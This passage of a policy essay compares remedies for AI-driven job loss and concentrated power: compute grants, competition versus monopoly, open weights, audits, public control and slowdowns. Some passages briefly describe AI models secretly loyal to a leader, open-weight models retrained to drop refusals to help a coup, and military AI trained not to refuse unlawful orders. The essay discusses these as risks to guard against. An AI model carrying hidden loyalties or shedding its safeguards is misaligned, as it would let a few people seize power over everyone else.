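Governments could also give people computing power instead of cash. Someone with the right to rent out one H100 chip at $4 an hour could earn about $35,000 a year, but only $3,500 if the rent fell to 40 cents. No country has enough chips to do this for everyone. Smaller public data centres, such as the CalCompute cluster that California planned in a 2025 law, are more realistic. They would mainly help researchers and small developers who can't afford to compete for chips, so they would do more to spread power than to replace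 wages.

### Would monopoly protect jobs?

Remedies for the two harms conflict most sharply over competition. Breaking up companies might limit their power but put more people out of work, because in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, competing employers automate too much and a single employer doesn't.

But most people work for companies that don't sell the most capable AI. Suppose very many employers compete, each task costs them $100 without AI, and AI costs its developers $30 per task to provide. If developers also compete, they charge $30, so employers save $70 per task and automate 70% of tasks. A monopoly developer would earn most by charging $65, so employers would save only $35 per task and automate 35%.

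| Market for AI | What employers pay per task | Tasks automated | Who receives the extra $12.25 per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing developers | $30 | 70% | Nobody |
| Monopoly developer | $65 | 35% | The AI's owners |
| Competing developers and a $35 tax | $65 | 35% | The public |

The monopoly price matches the best tax only because of the numbers in this example. But a high price always discourages automation in the same way as a tax, with the money going to AI owners instead of the public. A country can therefore slow automation without a monopoly by keeping developers competing and taxing what employers automate. The obstacle is political, because a legislature has to pass the tax and defend it against lobbying, while a monopolist can raise prices on its own.

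Competition also keeps prices down, which makes a slump less likely. The risk of excess automation therefore seems a poor reason to tolerate monopoly among AI developers.

Antitrust law is slow, however. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not order remedies until September 2025. An AI developer with a decisive lead might need only months to consolidate its power. Antitrust law would also do little to restrain a president.

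### Open weights and wider access

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't cut them off, which protects businesses and countries from depending on one company. Researchers can also look inside the model for hidden loyalties, though Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest they would need the training data too.

Open models make AI cheaper, so they probably speed up automation. If Growiec and colleagues are right that income will mostly go to owners of hardware, open models would also do little to spread it. People who download a model can also retrain it to drop its safeguards, including any refusal to help with a coup.

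Developers could instead share their best models with groups that restrain one another. If courts, opposition parties, journalists and rival companies had AI as good as the president's, they would be more likely to notice an abuse in time. This would affect few jobs and would not give everyone dangerous hacking abilities, although the developer shouldn't decide alone who gets access. OpenAI's April plan calls for universal access to AI, but that alone would not give everyone equally good agents or the same number of them.

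### Safeguards inside AI companies and armies

Audits for hidden loyalties would have little effect on jobs, apart from any effect of delaying new models. The main danger is that a spy or an ambitious official could exploit the access to models and training data that auditors would need. Several independent auditors would be safer than one government agency if they all had good security.

Employees who report problems need legal protection too. California's 2025 law protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic safety risks. It may not cover someone who reports that a model is secretly loyal to the chief executive, so lawmakers could explicitly add such reports.

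AI that refuses unlawful orders could replace some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide now. But a leader who controlled the legislature could first make the orders lawful, and one who controlled the AI's training could train it not to refuse. Armies could reduce the second risk by requiring people from more than one institution to approve any change to a military AI system.

Such safeguards might also speed up automation, because a government that trusted AI to obey the law could replace its soldiers and officials sooner. Keeping people in those roles would be a simpler protection, because they could refuse orders. It would do little to prevent mass unemployment, since the US armed forces and police employ about two million people, little more than 1% of the workforce.

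### Public control of AI

A government could stop company leaders from seizing power if it took over the most advanced AI projects. It could then use the income from AI to fund transfer payments, without having to tax reluctant owners. But the takeover would also give the head of state control of the best AI.

If the project funded most public spending while wages collapsed, the country could resemble an oil state after the nationalisations of the 1970s. Citizens would depend much more on a government that needed them much less. Strong courts and legislatures would reduce this risk but not remove it.

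A country could divide control of AI instead. A regulator can inspect AI projects without owning them, a wealth fund can hold shares without running the companies, and an army can buy from several suppliers. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating AI as a commons, a resource that people govern together. It also favours AI that people use as a tool over agents that act by themselves. These changes might reduce both harms, but whoever ran the data centres would also need to be restrained.

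### Slowing development

Slower progress would give workers time to change jobs and governments time to build a safety net. A delay of a few years would reduce output far less than the permanent limit on automation that Korinek and Suh simulated, and could still be long enough to set up a wealth fund or test audits.

The effect on power depends on who slows down. If company A is six months ahead of company B and only A pauses for three months, its lead halves. If both pause, A keeps its whole lead. If the law stops companies but exempts a secret military project, the pause could create the state monopoly described above.

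According to Byrne, some politicians, including Sanders and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, want to stop data centre construction. Scarcer compute would protect wages by making workers more expensive to replace. But it would also raise the rents that existing chip owners collect and make it harder for new developers to challenge them. O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on resource use, which could have the same drawback if the government gave the largest shares to the companies that already used the most.

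Slowing down together may be legally risky for AI companies. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

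Companies don't usually break US antitrust law just by holding similar views, so the subscribers will probably need evidence of an agreement. Their worry is still reasonable, because competitors who agree to delay new products in the name of safety could also be protecting their prices. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

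A law that slowed every developer equally would make a private agreement unnecessary. The Trump administration has mostly favored less regulation. Fortune (2026) reports that in December 2025 the president signed an executive order against burdensome state rules on AI. A national law would leave foreign developers free to continue, so a long slowdown would need an agreement between countries and a way to verify compliance.

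### The remedies side by side

The table assumes that each government carries out the policy competently.

| Remedy | Effect on economic harm | Effect on concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Replaces lost income and spending | Helps people resist, unless the ruler can stop their payments |
| Automation tax | Slows layoffs and raises money | Small |
| Capital tax | Funds transfers, but may lower wages before full automation | Reduces owners' wealth if countries coordinate |
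| Consumption tax | Funds transfers | Barely limits owners who reinvest |
| Public wealth fund | Provides income that grows with profits | Depends on who votes the shares and whether the state still regulates |
| Antitrust action against AI developers | Lowers prices, but may speed up layoffs | Reduces it slowly |
| Open weights | Probably speed up automation | Reduce dependence on developers, but can spread AI without safeguards |
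| Loyalty audits and law-abiding AI | Small | Reduce the risk of a power grab |
| State control of AI | Could fund transfers | Moves the danger from companies to the government |
| Slowing all developers | Gives people time to adjust | Reduces it if nobody continues in secret |
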